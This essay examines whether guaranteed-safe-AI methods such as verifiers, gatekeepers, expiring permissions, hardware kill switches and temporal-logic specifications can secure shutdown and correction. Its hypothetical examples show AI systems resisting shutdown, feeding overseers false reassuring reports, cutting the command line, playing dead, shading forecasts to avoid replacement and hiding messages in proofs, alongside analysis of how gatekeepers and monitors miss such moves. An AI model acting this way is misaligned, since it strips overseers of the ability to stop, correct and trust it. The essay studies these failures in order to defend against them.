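# Shutdown and corrigibility as formal specifications in guaranteed safe AI

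## What corrigibility is and what guaranteed safe AI promises

A corrigible AI system accepts shutdown and correction by its human overseers and does not resist, evade or manipulate them. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee using a mathematical model of the world, a written specification of what is acceptable, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Whether these approaches can guarantee corrigibility depends on whether we can state "the AI lets us stop and correct it" exactly enough for a machine to check.

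A programmer can write a simple program that halts when it receives a signal, and can check that it does. Shutdown is harder to guarantee when a system is capable enough to affect whether the signal arrives. For example, an AI could send its operator a false report that keeps her away from the shutdown button. She would lose the power to stop it, even though it never disobeyed a command.

### Why a goal-directed system has a reason to avoid shutdown

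In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion with an argument about agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent has a utility function U, which gives a number to every possible course of events, and it picks the action with the highest expected number. For example, a delivery robot's U might count parcels delivered. The robot will deliver forty more if it runs until evening, but none if someone switches it off at noon. Any plan that keeps the switch out of reach therefore scores higher than an otherwise equal plan that does not, even though U contains no term for survival.

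The same reasoning applies to correction. Suppose the programmers meant to install a different function, U\*, and now want to swap it in. The agent compares futures using U, and a future in which it pursues U\* usually scores badly by U, even if the agent learns that its programmers made a mistake. Stephen Omohundro, whose earlier analysis Soares and colleagues take up, called the tendency to resist such changes "goal-content integrity". It becomes a practical problem only once an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, preventing the button from being pressed, manipulating the programmers or building new agents that have no button.

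Their broad description of a corrigible agent has four parts. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. This is too loose to compute with, so Soares and colleagues cut the problem down to a single shutdown button and three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. For this miniature they set five desiderata, which in plain words are:

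1. When the programmers press the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to cause the press, whether by its own hand or by getting someone else to do it.
4. The agent builds subagents and successors only in so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent does its ordinary task as well as it can.

The last item rules out the trivial solution of a machine that never does anything. The demand that the agent neither prevent nor cause the press is harder to meet than it looks, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the task is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, the chance of a press is one half, and shutting down after a press is worth c. Normal behaviour is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c. If the agent can mislead the programmers in a way that lowers the task's value to 9 and the chance of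 a press to one in ten, misleading them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is more than normal behaviour whenever c is below 7.75. Raising c can create the opposite incentive. If the agent can behave alarmingly enough to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, again lowering the task's value to 9, doing so is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is more than normal behaviour whenever c is above 10.25.

Soares and colleagues prove in general that a low enough shutdown payoff makes it worthwhile for an agent to sacrifice utility on any manipulation that makes a press less likely, and that a high enough payoff does the same for any that makes a press more likely. As manipulation takes less utility, the two thresholds in the example approach 10, the value of the task, and the margin for error shrinks to zero. Utility indifference, the best known of the partial solutions, is based on matching the shutdown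 payoff to the value of the task. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five desiderata.

### What guaranteed safe AI requires

Omohundro also co-wrote, with sixteen others, the position paper that gave guaranteed safe AI its name, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper starts from the weakness of testing. Testers can find failures, but a clean result does not bound the failures they missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. For systems that could do great harm, the paper calls for a positive, quantitative argument that the system is safe, as engineers provide for aircraft and nuclear plants.

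"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines an AI system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by one or more world models, one or more safety specifications, and a verifier (Definition 3.1). The definition comes with three criteria. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model, which may be a formal proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a guarantee that holds in the limit of unlimited computation. The world model must cover every potential future effect of the AI and its environment that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

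A car approaching a pedestrian crossing illustrates the whole scheme. The *specification* is that the car never enters the crossing while someone is on it. The *world model* contains a few assumptions: the car travels at no more than 50 km/h, its sensors detect a pedestrian at least 40 metres before the crossing, the pedestrian is already on the crossing at that point, the brakes respond within half a second, and they then slow the car by at least 6 metres per second per second. The *proof* uses school physics. At 50 km/h the car covers about 7 metres before the brakes respond and another 16 while braking, so it stops within about 23 metres, less than the 40 available. At lower speeds it stops sooner. The conclusion holds for every case the model allows, including cases that were never tested.

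Real proposals are richer than this. A specification may cap the probability of an event or concern the order in which things happen. It may also be counterfactual, concerning what would have happened had the AI acted otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues note that reward functions, the usual way of telling a learning system what to do, typically cannot express such properties. They also require that a specification can be completely satisfied, so that the system is under no pressure to keep optimising after that. The world model can range from a simulator that engineers write by hand to one that an AI learns from data. For the verifier, finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check it, so people need to trust only the checker.

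By design, the scheme does not depend on what goes on inside the AI. If the verifier can establish that the outputs satisfy the specification, the guarantee holds even for a system that nobody can interpret. Soares and colleagues, by contrast, wrote their desiderata about incentives, and they argued against designs that leave a bad incentive in place and block the ways of acting on it. They argued that a penalty for deception would lead the agent to search for ways of misleading people that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception, and they thought it a mistake to run such a search at all, even one expected to fail. A component that vets each output before it takes effect likewise blocks actions without removing any bad incentive behind them.

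Guaranteed safe AI has an advantage over a list of penalties because a proof covers every action the model allows, including those the programmers never thought of. But if the definition of deception is too narrow, the verifier will approve any deception that the definition leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable against a system that is very good at planning.

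Their paper discusses corrigibility only briefly. They separate "conservative" predicates, which aim to be sufficient for safety, from predicates that make a system "more safe, even if they do not ensure safe behaviour", and they cite the 2015 paper as an example of the second kind. This classification seems right, because an AI that always stops on command can do a great deal of damage before anyone gives the command. Conversely, an AI that is guaranteed not to cause harm need not be stoppable.

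They also mention cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and an AI share a reward function that only the human knows, so the AI has to learn from the human what to do. The hope is that this will encourage corrigibility as Soares and colleagues defined it in 2015. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty about the goal would be enough. Their example is an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction but uncertain what that consists of. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

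### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research. Its founding director was David Dalrymple, first author on the position paper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the programme's thesis, which centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted safeguard that lets an autonomous agent operate only within agreed specifications. Frontier models, the most capable general systems of the day, would help experts write the world model and the specifications, and would also search for proofs. A further model would be trained until its behaviour was easy to verify. A backup policy would take over when verification of the main one failed.

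Supporters of guaranteed safe AI had political hopes as ambitious as their technical ones. They thought that if demonstrations on power grids or clinical trials showed the approach to be feasible, fast enough and profitable enough, rival developers might find it rational to agree to use frontier AI only within such safeguards.

The plan changed within two years. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview of 28 November, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped selecting a team for the main machine-learning phase. Frontier models had advanced faster than he expected, many of the abilities the team was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive by default, and he thought that probably no applicant would have won the award. He proposed instead to widen the toolkit for writing models and checking proofs, and his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally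 verified firewall. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reported on 30 April that Dalrymple, after almost three years in the post, had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start. He stayed on as a technical adviser.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the thesis, followed in May 2026. It moves the £18m once meant for machine learning into the toolkit and makes cybersecurity the first field of application. Ammann writes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient. The programme is no longer organised around the gatekeeper, which in 2024 was the intended way to deploy powerful AI. Certified controllers for physical systems remain among the later applications, but ARIA dropped the planned second round of funding for them. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded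 AI* programme page, £22m now goes to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

Neither version 1.1 of the thesis, from 2024, nor version 2.0 sets corrigibility as a specification, and neither asks for a proof that an AI will obey a shutdown command. The closest thing in both is a limit on harm. Dalrymple's example is an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt had the AI done nothing, and Ammann keeps a limit of the same form. A controller could meet that limit and still ignore an order to stop, as long as ignoring it caused no injury included in the model. Both versions also include run-time monitoring and backup controllers, and Ammann adds tools that help people follow fast-moving work by AI agents. Monitoring and these tools help people notice problems, and a backup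 controller gives them a trusted system to fall back on, but none of these constrains how the AI treats the people in charge of it.

ARIA's programme probably omits corrigibility because its examples are mostly bounded tasks, such as dispatching electricity or allocating radio channels, where a controller has little opportunity to influence its operator. The shutdown problem concerns agents with enough general ability to do so. Still, nobody can cite the programme as a successful or failed attempt to verify corrigibility.

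### Writing the property down and trusting the proof

Such an attempt could fail in two different ways. The first is that the formula may not capture the property. An AI could satisfy "Whenever the overseer presses the button, the AI halts within one second" by making sure nobody ever presses the button, even though the formula looks like a fair statement of the first desideratum. A flawless model of the world would not fix this, because the fault is in the formula itself.

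The attempt could also fail because the model is wrong, even if the formula is perfect. On an icy road, the car's brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second. It would then need about 55 metres to stop but have only 40, so it would run into the crossing even though every line of the proof is still valid. A shutdown proof is vulnerable to the same problem if, for instance, its model assumes that every command sent reaches the machine.

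Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate how much model error weakens a safety proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in the real world. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, that lower bound is about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so people can examine them. They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

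The first reply is sound, although it defends the method more than any particular guarantee. The second does not show enough, because a model that lets an AI predict the world is of little use to an auditor who cannot read it. The method's proponents themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. That gap might be tolerable for a power grid, where human behaviour is peripheral to the model. In a specification of corrigibility, however, the overseer is a person, and the proof must cover whether the AI has manipulated that person.

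## Shutdown and correction supplied by the system around the AI

Most guaranteed-safe AI proposals put the power to halt the AI in the components around it, where it should work whether or not the AI is willing to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues treat it as a core feature of the approach that the AI never acts on the world directly, because the verifier must approve every output before it takes effect. They relate the idea to older "boxing" proposals, which try to confine an AI and control what comes out of it.

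Soares and colleagues asked what would make an agent leave its shutdown button alone. If the agent would interfere with the button, the question is how much of what they wanted an external system can provide.

### From an approved output to a safe state

The gatekeeper's approval is reliable only if its world model is accurate, and the world may stop matching the model after the approval. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate, and disabling the AI if any appear. For example, the safety proof for a car may assume that full braking slows it by at least 6 metres per second every second. If a monitor measures only 2 metres per second every second during full braking, it has detected a false assumption, even if the car has not yet hit anyone and the cause, such as ice or worn brake pads, is unknown. Dalrymple's 2024 programme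 thesis proposes monitoring in particular the sensor inputs and estimates on which the safety certificate depends.

Disabling the AI can itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They conclude that a guaranteed-safe system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring operations to a safe state when the main AI is disabled. In their fuller description of such a car, the AI must follow a whole rulebook in the situations its designers planned for, and a smaller core of safety rules everywhere else. The backup has its own world model, which rests on fewer assumptions. For instance, the main model might depend on legible lane markings and a working radar, while the backup's model depends only on the brakes and steering responding. The backup drives less well, but its safety proof holds in more unexpected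 situations.

The handover also has to happen early enough. Dalrymple explains the timing in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can, with very high probability, keep the system safe from then on. At each time step, the gatekeeper calculates the probability that the AI's proposed action will lead to an unrecoverable state. If that probability is too high, the backup controller takes over.

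Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary queue, and its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It covers 15 metres before the brakes respond and another 75 while stopping, so the backup controller needs at least 90 metres to stop it. The car is 100 metres from the queue, and the AI proposes to hold its speed for another half second, which would leave only 85 metres. The gatekeeper rejects the proposal, and the backup controller starts braking while the car still has room to stop.

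The safety argument is by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state. Suppose it is in a recoverable state at step n. If the AI's action passes the check, the state at step n + 1 is very probably recoverable too. If the action fails the check, the backup takes over from a state it can handle. Engineers can prove before deployment that this rule works, but the check has to run during operation because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, making it impossible to check them all in advance.

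"Very probably" has to be a demanding standard here. If the risk of leaving the recoverable states is at most δ per step, the risk over n steps is at most nδ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so a limit of one in a million per step guarantees only that the risk over an hour is at most 3.6 per cent. A limit of one in a billion lowers that bound to about one in 28,000.

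In these proposals the backup takes over automatically after a failed check or a mismatch with the model. Engineers could easily add the overseer's command as another trigger. The induction would then show that the backup can take over safely whenever the command comes, because the system stays in recoverable states. An AI that ran a power grid so close to its limits that nobody dared switch it off would fail the check. This covers part of what Soares and colleagues meant by preserving people's ability to correct the system.

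The result covers only the state of the car or the grid, and someone still has to decide to give the command. The monitor does little to protect that decision, because it detects only departures from the model and so misses any manipulation the model permits. If the model allows an operator to press the button or leave it alone on any day, for any reason, the monitor won't flag an operator whom the AI has talked out of pressing it.

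### Permission that expires

Shutdown can also be the default. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a finite period, after which operations shut down or move to a safe mode unless the verifier has cleared the system again. They point out that the time limit makes verification easier, since the proof covers less time, and makes the guarantee more reliable.

Because the AI's permission expires unless it is renewed, the AI also stops when its overseer does nothing. With only a shutdown button, it would keep running while the overseer was asleep, locked out of the building or cut off from the network. Jamming the line between the overseer and the machine would disable the button, but it would also block the renewal, so the AI would still stop.

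In a 2023 review of core AI safety problems, Dalrymple proposed addressing corrigibility with a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button. The timer shuts the AI down, and the score designers use to select its behaviour during training ignores everything that happens after the timer runs out. Suppose the delivery robot's time ends at noon and its score counts only the parcels it delivers by then. The forty parcels it could deliver in the afternoon would add nothing to its score, so it has no reason to resist being shut down at noon.

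The AI would still have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off at ten, because the rest of the morning's parcels count. The timer makes the shutdown problem smaller by limiting what the AI can gain, but the problem is unchanged within each period. Dalrymple also recognised that the argument fails if training produces an AI whose real goals extend beyond the deadline, and he relied on formal verification to rule that out. He hoped for a policy that would also put considerable weight on shutting itself down gracefully and on time.

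Expiring permission also lets people correct an AI without modifying the running agent. They edit the specification or the world model between periods, and the verifier uses the new version to decide whether the AI may continue. Soares and colleagues instead imagined programmers replacing a running agent's utility function. Suppose a grid controller has kept within all its limits for a month, but has done so by repeatedly cutting power to the same district. The engineers add a rule that no district may lose power more than twice a month. The old controller can no longer pass verification, so its permission expires unless they retrain it. It could not have prevented this by guarding its own code, because the engineers changed the specification instead.

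Dalrymple's thesis includes plans for a version-control system for models and specifications, similar to the ones programmers use for code, and for ways to let affected groups make go/no-go decisions about each new deployment. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Dalrymple compared the auditing to code review at large software companies, where three people sign off on every piece. He also suggested using language models to find gaps in a specification. A model that predicts human reactions can search for courses of events that satisfy the current specification but would distress people, and show those events to the people who wrote the specification.

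The same gate could apply to successor systems. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once good specifications and scalable methods exist, verifying each new AI against them will take far fewer resources. Their point is about resources, but it also bears on the requirement that an agent build only successors that obey shutdown commands. If no system can run without permission, a successor must meet the same specification as the AI that built it, and nobody has to prove that the first AI had this as a goal.

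This works if the gate recognises that a program is a successor. An AI might submit a new program openly, but it might also send a contractor useful advice on training models, which he then follows on computers the gate does not control. To block that advice, the verifier would need a world model that covers what the contractor is likely to do with it.

### Kill switches in hardware

Software that enforces expiry is only as reliable as the machine it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending the proofs to the physical level. The paper argues that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people can demand a safety proof for each action an AI recommends and check it on cheap,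 extremely reliable hardware.

The scheme, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, starts with simple components such as sensors, memory and processors. Each comes with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, including a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers then combine these components into larger devices and verify them part by part. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark used "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, a much stronger standard than an argument that would persuade a judge.

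Several of the proposed devices are forms of external shutdown. A "mortal" chip stops working after a set time, a geofenced chip works only in a permitted area, and another kind has a kill switch or throttle that someone can operate remotely. Sensors would erase their private keys if anyone tampered with the sensors. A device uses its private key, a secret number, to sign its messages so that others can check where they came from. If an attacker opens a camera to feed it false pictures, the camera erases its key, and the rest of the system can reject its unsigned pictures. This matters for shutdown because an overseer who sees false pictures may not know that something needs to be stopped.

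Such a proof could cover, for example, a chip that every 24 hours needs a new licence signed with the overseer's key to keep working. The theorem might state that if the chip matches its design, the physical assumptions hold and nobody can forge the signature, then the chip stops computing at most 24 hours after its last valid licence, whatever software it is running. Covering all software is valuable because the proof then applies to every possible AI, whatever its capabilities or goals, and needs no theory of the AI.

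The theorem does not cover the overseer's reasons for signing, so a signature is valid even if the AI has deceived the person who gave it. The theorem also does not establish whether a copy of the AI is running on other chips, or whether it is safe to stop this one while it is steering a car.

Dalrymple discussed some of these gaps on the podcast while describing his hardware proposal for enforcing agreements on AI development. He said it would be useful only if most of the world's computing power for frontier training had the guarantee built in. Encrypting a trained model so that it runs only on such chips would make copying it less useful. To detect tampering, he suggested cameras inside the server and radios that sense millimetre-scale changes in its metal case. If the signal that everything is in order disappeared, millions of tiny fuses in the chip would burn out, and he thought repairing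 them would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But he thought it would be very difficult to be completely sure that the tamper detection had no exploitable flaws, so the engineering, though strong, does not meet Tegmark's standard of physical impossibility.

Dalrymple also opposed giving anyone the power to disable devices entirely from a distance. He wanted some small computations to remain possible whatever the authorities decided, and he wanted rule changes to require a quorum of stakeholders. A quorum protects against an overseer who abuses the switch, but it can make correction easier to obstruct. The voting rule determines how many people an AI must persuade to keep running. If a change needs five votes out of seven, an AI can block it by winning over three people. If the AI's permission expires unless five people vote to renew it, the AI has to win over five.

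In an online discussion of the 2023 paper, *provably safe ai*, one of its authors claimed that proof checking and cryptographic hardware could make even powerful systems obey rules that humanity selects. Hardware may be able to enforce the rules once people have selected them, but it does not protect the selection process.

### Carey's verified shutdown module

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already argued for a verified shutdown mechanism, but for a different kind of AI, one that learns its values from a human through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). He found that such an AI may ignore a shutdown command if its designers have made a mistake in its reward function, and he thought such mistakes were realistic. Because a shutdown button is meant for when other assurances have failed, he argued that it should not depend on the designers having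 got everything else right. He proposed a small, simple shutdown module, ideally with code that people could rigorously verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained large errors.

Carey illustrates the case with a game in which there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI's reward function contains a sign error. A cautious action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a faulty AI always takes the risky action. The loss of 50 therefore happens 5 per cent of the time and lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever he does. Carey then hard-codes the AI to obey a shutdown order that the human can give after the risky action but before the damage. This does not correct the AI's values, but the human now gets 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when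 it does not, for an average of 0.9.

Carey then gives the AI a way to avoid the state in which the human can order a shutdown. The faulty AI uses it, so the order never comes and the disaster happens again, even though the hard-coded rule works as its designers intended.

He also considers rewarding the AI for shutting down. If the reward is large, the AI shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gains nothing. If the reward equals what the AI would expect to gain by continuing from that point, the AI accepts shutdown when avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button when doing so brings a small gain, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else.

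Carey concludes that a verified module is only one of three things a value-learning system needs:

1. A small verified module watches for shutdown commands and can override the AI's actions.
2. The AI has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The AI has some small incentive to keep the module.

These conditions should hold even if the reward function, the AI's prior beliefs or its set of available actions is wrong in any of a wide range of ways. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such systems within CIRL, but he left open how to make an AI properly indifferent to shutdown.

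Verifying the module's code helps only with the override. The other conditions concern the large, unverified part of the system. A gatekeeper offers another way to meet them, since it can refuse any output that would damage or bypass the module without changing the AI's incentives. The claim to prove is then about the effects of the AI's outputs instead of its motives. That is probably much easier to prove when the AI might cut a cable or delete a program. It is harder when the AI might avoid shutdown by influencing the person who is supposed to press the button.

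A gatekeeper is also a poor substitute for Carey's module in one respect. Its proof checker can be small, but its decisions also depend on the specification and the world model, which may be enormous. An error in either could lead it to approve a dangerous output. This is a good reason to have a separate stop, in hardware or in a module like Carey's, that works without the world model.

### The case that a gate makes corrigibility unnecessary

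Supporters of external control can argue that it makes a corrigible disposition unnecessary. An incorrigible AI is dangerous because it may resist correction. It has no way to do so if every action has to pass the gate, the gate admits only actions that meet the specification, and permission lapses at the end of each period. In a 2023 list, Dalrymple similarly proposed keeping superintelligent capabilities in a box and extracting only plans for bounded tasks, over finite periods, that verifiably meet safety criteria. He thought this could work even if the AI never valued human beings for their own sake.

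The list also addresses the worry that a superintelligence could fool its supervisors. Training that rewards an AI for plans that people like also rewards plans that merely look good. Dalrymple wanted people to audit the formal specification instead, and to use their reactions to simulated outcomes only to discover safety properties they had forgotten. The AI would then gain nothing in training by misleading them.

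On the podcast he described a stricter version. People give the contained AI a formal problem that has exactly one best solution. The AI must return the solution with a proof that it is correct and unique. A checker inside the box examines the proof, and only the solution comes out. The proof stays inside because a theorem can have many proofs, and the AI could hide a message in its choice among them. With only one acceptable answer, the AI has almost no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. No one converses with the powerful system, since weaker AI assistants, which pose no catastrophic risk, help people write the problems.

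This is a better defence against manipulation than a filter for manipulative text, because it removes most of the choices the AI could use to manipulate anyone. It depends on people finding problems with a unique or nearly unique solution. In the 2024 interview, Dalrymple described the whole arrangement as mostly theoretical.

On his account, the gate replaces a good disposition only for a limited range of systems. Safeguarded AI was meant for a middle period, when systems are too powerful to put on the internet or even to let people talk to, but can still be contained with a serious effort. His median guess was that this period would last six or seven years. He thought it would be "hubris" to try to contain the far more capable systems beyond it, since one might discover new scientific principles that undermine its containment before anyone noticed. Those systems would have to behave well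 in any situation.

The method also suits only a minority of economically valuable work, in Dalrymple's view. He expected it to produce special-purpose agents, such as one that only makes antibodies, and said it would not produce remote workers who could do any job. The gate was not meant for a general assistant that talks to its users all day, which has far more opportunity to influence them.

### Approved outputs that influence the overseer

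Even within those limits, the argument depends on people remaining free to use the controls. People decide whether to renew an AI's permission, edit its specification or stop it early, but the AI's approved outputs may influence all of these decisions.

Suppose engineers ask for the cheapest controller that will keep a power grid within safe limits for 30 days. The best solution postpones maintenance on the old gas plants that the backup controller relies on, because maintenance costs money now and its benefits come later. On the thirtieth day, the backup could still keep the grid safe, but at several times the usual cost, so the engineers renew the controller's permission to run. The controller passed every check, and the timer on its permission worked. But dependence on the controller was part of the best solution to the problem the engineers set, so it could arise without the AI scheming,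 and a proof that the solution was unique would not have prevented it.

The information an AI reports can have the same effect. Suppose the specification allows an AI's demand forecasts to be wrong by up to 5 per cent, and the operators will not change controllers when they expect demand above 103 units. If the AI's best estimate is 100, it can report 104 and remain within the permitted error, and the operators will put off replacing it. A tighter tolerance would leave less room for this, but would not help when the best estimate is close to the threshold.

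A limit on blackouts or forecasting errors therefore does not protect the overseer's decisions. The specification must also constrain the AI's influence over the people who can renew, edit or stop it. Dalrymple concedes something close to this in his list, where he wrote that a timer lets people change course periodically as long as the specification is good enough to keep most of them physically and mentally intact. So the external shutdown relies on a specification that already protects people's minds to some degree.

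To limit such influence, Dalrymple proposed penalising a plan according to how far it moves the world from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI had acted. The world model would also treat human decisions as deeply uncertain, without assigning them precise probabilities. An AI that tried to steer people back to the expected course could not count on succeeding, and he argued that leaving people alone would best limit the largest possible divergence.

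In the discussion of his list, a commenter asked how anyone could check whether an AI's arguments were misleading people without first specifying human values. Dalrymple answered that the AI would argue only for the descriptive claim that its plan meets the specification, and that people would settle the normative questions before or while writing the specification. He accepted that someone could misuse the method by replacing the deliberately vague model of human behaviour with a detailed model of how people respond to language, and that the resulting policy would then probably try to persuade people. Without such misuse, he expected the penalty and the uncertainty about human decisions to steer the search away from propaganda.

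That raised the question of how to measure divergence, since any useful plan has many side effects on what people do. For example, cheaper electricity changes when people run their washing machines and perhaps how they vote. The rule has to allow such effects but still forbid propaganda.

Restricting the AI to descriptive arguments would not have helped with the grid controller, which influenced its overseers without making any argument. A record of those 30 days would not show whether it had influenced them, since the engineers might have renewed its permission anyway. Finding out would require comparing the engineers' decision with the one they would have made if the AI had produced a different controller.

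## Writing shutdown as a property that can be checked

The comparison between two controllers builds on a simpler duty to stop when told, which the EU AI Act states in natural language. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Article 14(4)(e) is the Act's only provision requiring the capacity to halt to be part of the system itself. Under this provision, the overseer of a high-risk AI system must be able to use a "stop" button or something similar to make the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

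A verifier can check such a duty only if it is written as a formula about the world model. Suppose the model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available to the AI in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Labels mark relevant facts about each state, such as *press* (the overseer has given the shutdown command) and *off* (the system has shut down). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a run is one sequence of states that the policy may produce.

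### Stopping by a deadline

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. In it, the duty to stop becomes the response formula:

G(press → F≤k off)

G means "at every step of the run", the arrow means "if … then", and F≤k means "at some point within the next k steps". The formula therefore requires that at every step, if the overseer has pressed the button, the system is off within k steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second and k = 10, the system has one second to shut down.

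*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) defines both F and G using the operator "until". The formula a U≤k b is true if b becomes true within k steps and a is true at every step before that. F≤k off is the case where a is always true and b is "off". G can then be defined using F and negation, because a condition always holds if it never fails to hold.

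The label *off* should mark only states in which the system has halted safely and cannot restart itself. Otherwise, a controller that shuts down for a tenth of a second and then restarts itself satisfies the formula. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, avoid this problem by modelling shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. In their terms, an agent is "playing dead" if it moves to a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can leave. The definition of a safe state can also include other conditions, such as that the agent has created no remote subagents.

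The deadline also makes it possible to show, by watching the machine, that it has broken the rule. Without a deadline, the formula is G(press → F off), which only requires the machine to stop eventually. An engineer who sees it still running a year after a press cannot conclude that it has broken this rule, because it may stop tomorrow. With k = 10, the engineer can conclude this after ten steps without a shutdown.

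In formal methods, a safety property is one whose violations always show up in some finite part of a run. "Eventually off" is a liveness property, which no finite part of a run can show to be violated. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, so their safety specifications may include liveness properties. The narrower sense is better for shutdown, because it requires the system to be off by a deadline, and a run-time monitor can detect a missed deadline.

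No real machine stops with certainty. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), one of the languages that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for specifications, allows for a small chance of failure:

P≥1[G(press → P≥0.999[F≤k off])]

The inner part, P≥0.999[F≤k off], is true in a state if the probability of reaching *off* from that state within k steps is at least 0.999. The outer part requires that, with probability 1, the inner part is true in every *press* state that the run passes through.

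The threshold applies to each press separately. If the overseers test the button ten times a year, the chance that at least one test fails can be as high as 1 per cent. Limiting that chance to one in a thousand would take a threshold of 0.9999 per press.

A single failed stop no longer proves a violation, since the specification tolerates one failure in a thousand. Proving a violation requires a finite collection of ways the system can miss the deadline after a press, with a total probability above 0.001. A verifier can search the model for such a collection, whereas a monitor records only the run that happens. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) shows that, for fully probabilistic systems, safety properties have only finite counterexamples and liveness properties have none.

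Under the standard convention, a PCTL formula is true in a Markov decision process only if it is true for every policy (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020, *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*). A proof under this convention holds for any AI that might choose the actions in the model, as with the chip that stops without a fresh licence. Engineers can instead fix the policy of one particular AI and check the formula only for that policy.

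### A button that nobody presses

The response formula has a serious defect, as a small example shows. A line connects the overseer's button to the machine. In the model, *press* means that her command has arrived. At each of three steps, she presses with probability 0.1 if the line is intact and she has not yet pressed. The machine is always off one step after she presses.

If the AI leaves the line alone, the run has four possible outcomes. She presses at step one (probability 0.1), at step two (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), at step three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081) or not at all (0.9³ = 0.729). The formula is true in all four cases. The chance of a press is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271.

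If the AI cuts the line before step one, no command ever arrives, so the chance of a press is 0 and the formula is still true. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, which logicians call vacuous truth. For example, someone who promises to bring an umbrella if it rains cannot break the promise on a dry day. A machine with no off switch would satisfy the formula for the same reason.

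The defect can even make the check favour an AI that cuts the line. Suppose the machine halts after only 99 per cent of presses. The system then fails the check if the AI leaves the line alone, because 0.99 is below 0.999, but passes if the AI cuts it. A developer who searched for a policy that passed would therefore find the one that cuts the line.

One response is to apply the label *press* to the moment when the overseer pushes the button, whether or not the signal arrives. This is possible in a model like that of *Human Control* (2023), which represents the human's command, the AI's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate variables. Cutting the line then violates the formula, because with probability 0.271 she presses and nothing happens. But the AI can still satisfy the formula by making her less likely to press and obeying whenever she does. If a false, reassuring report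 lowers her chance of pressing to 0.02 at each step, the overall chance falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.059.

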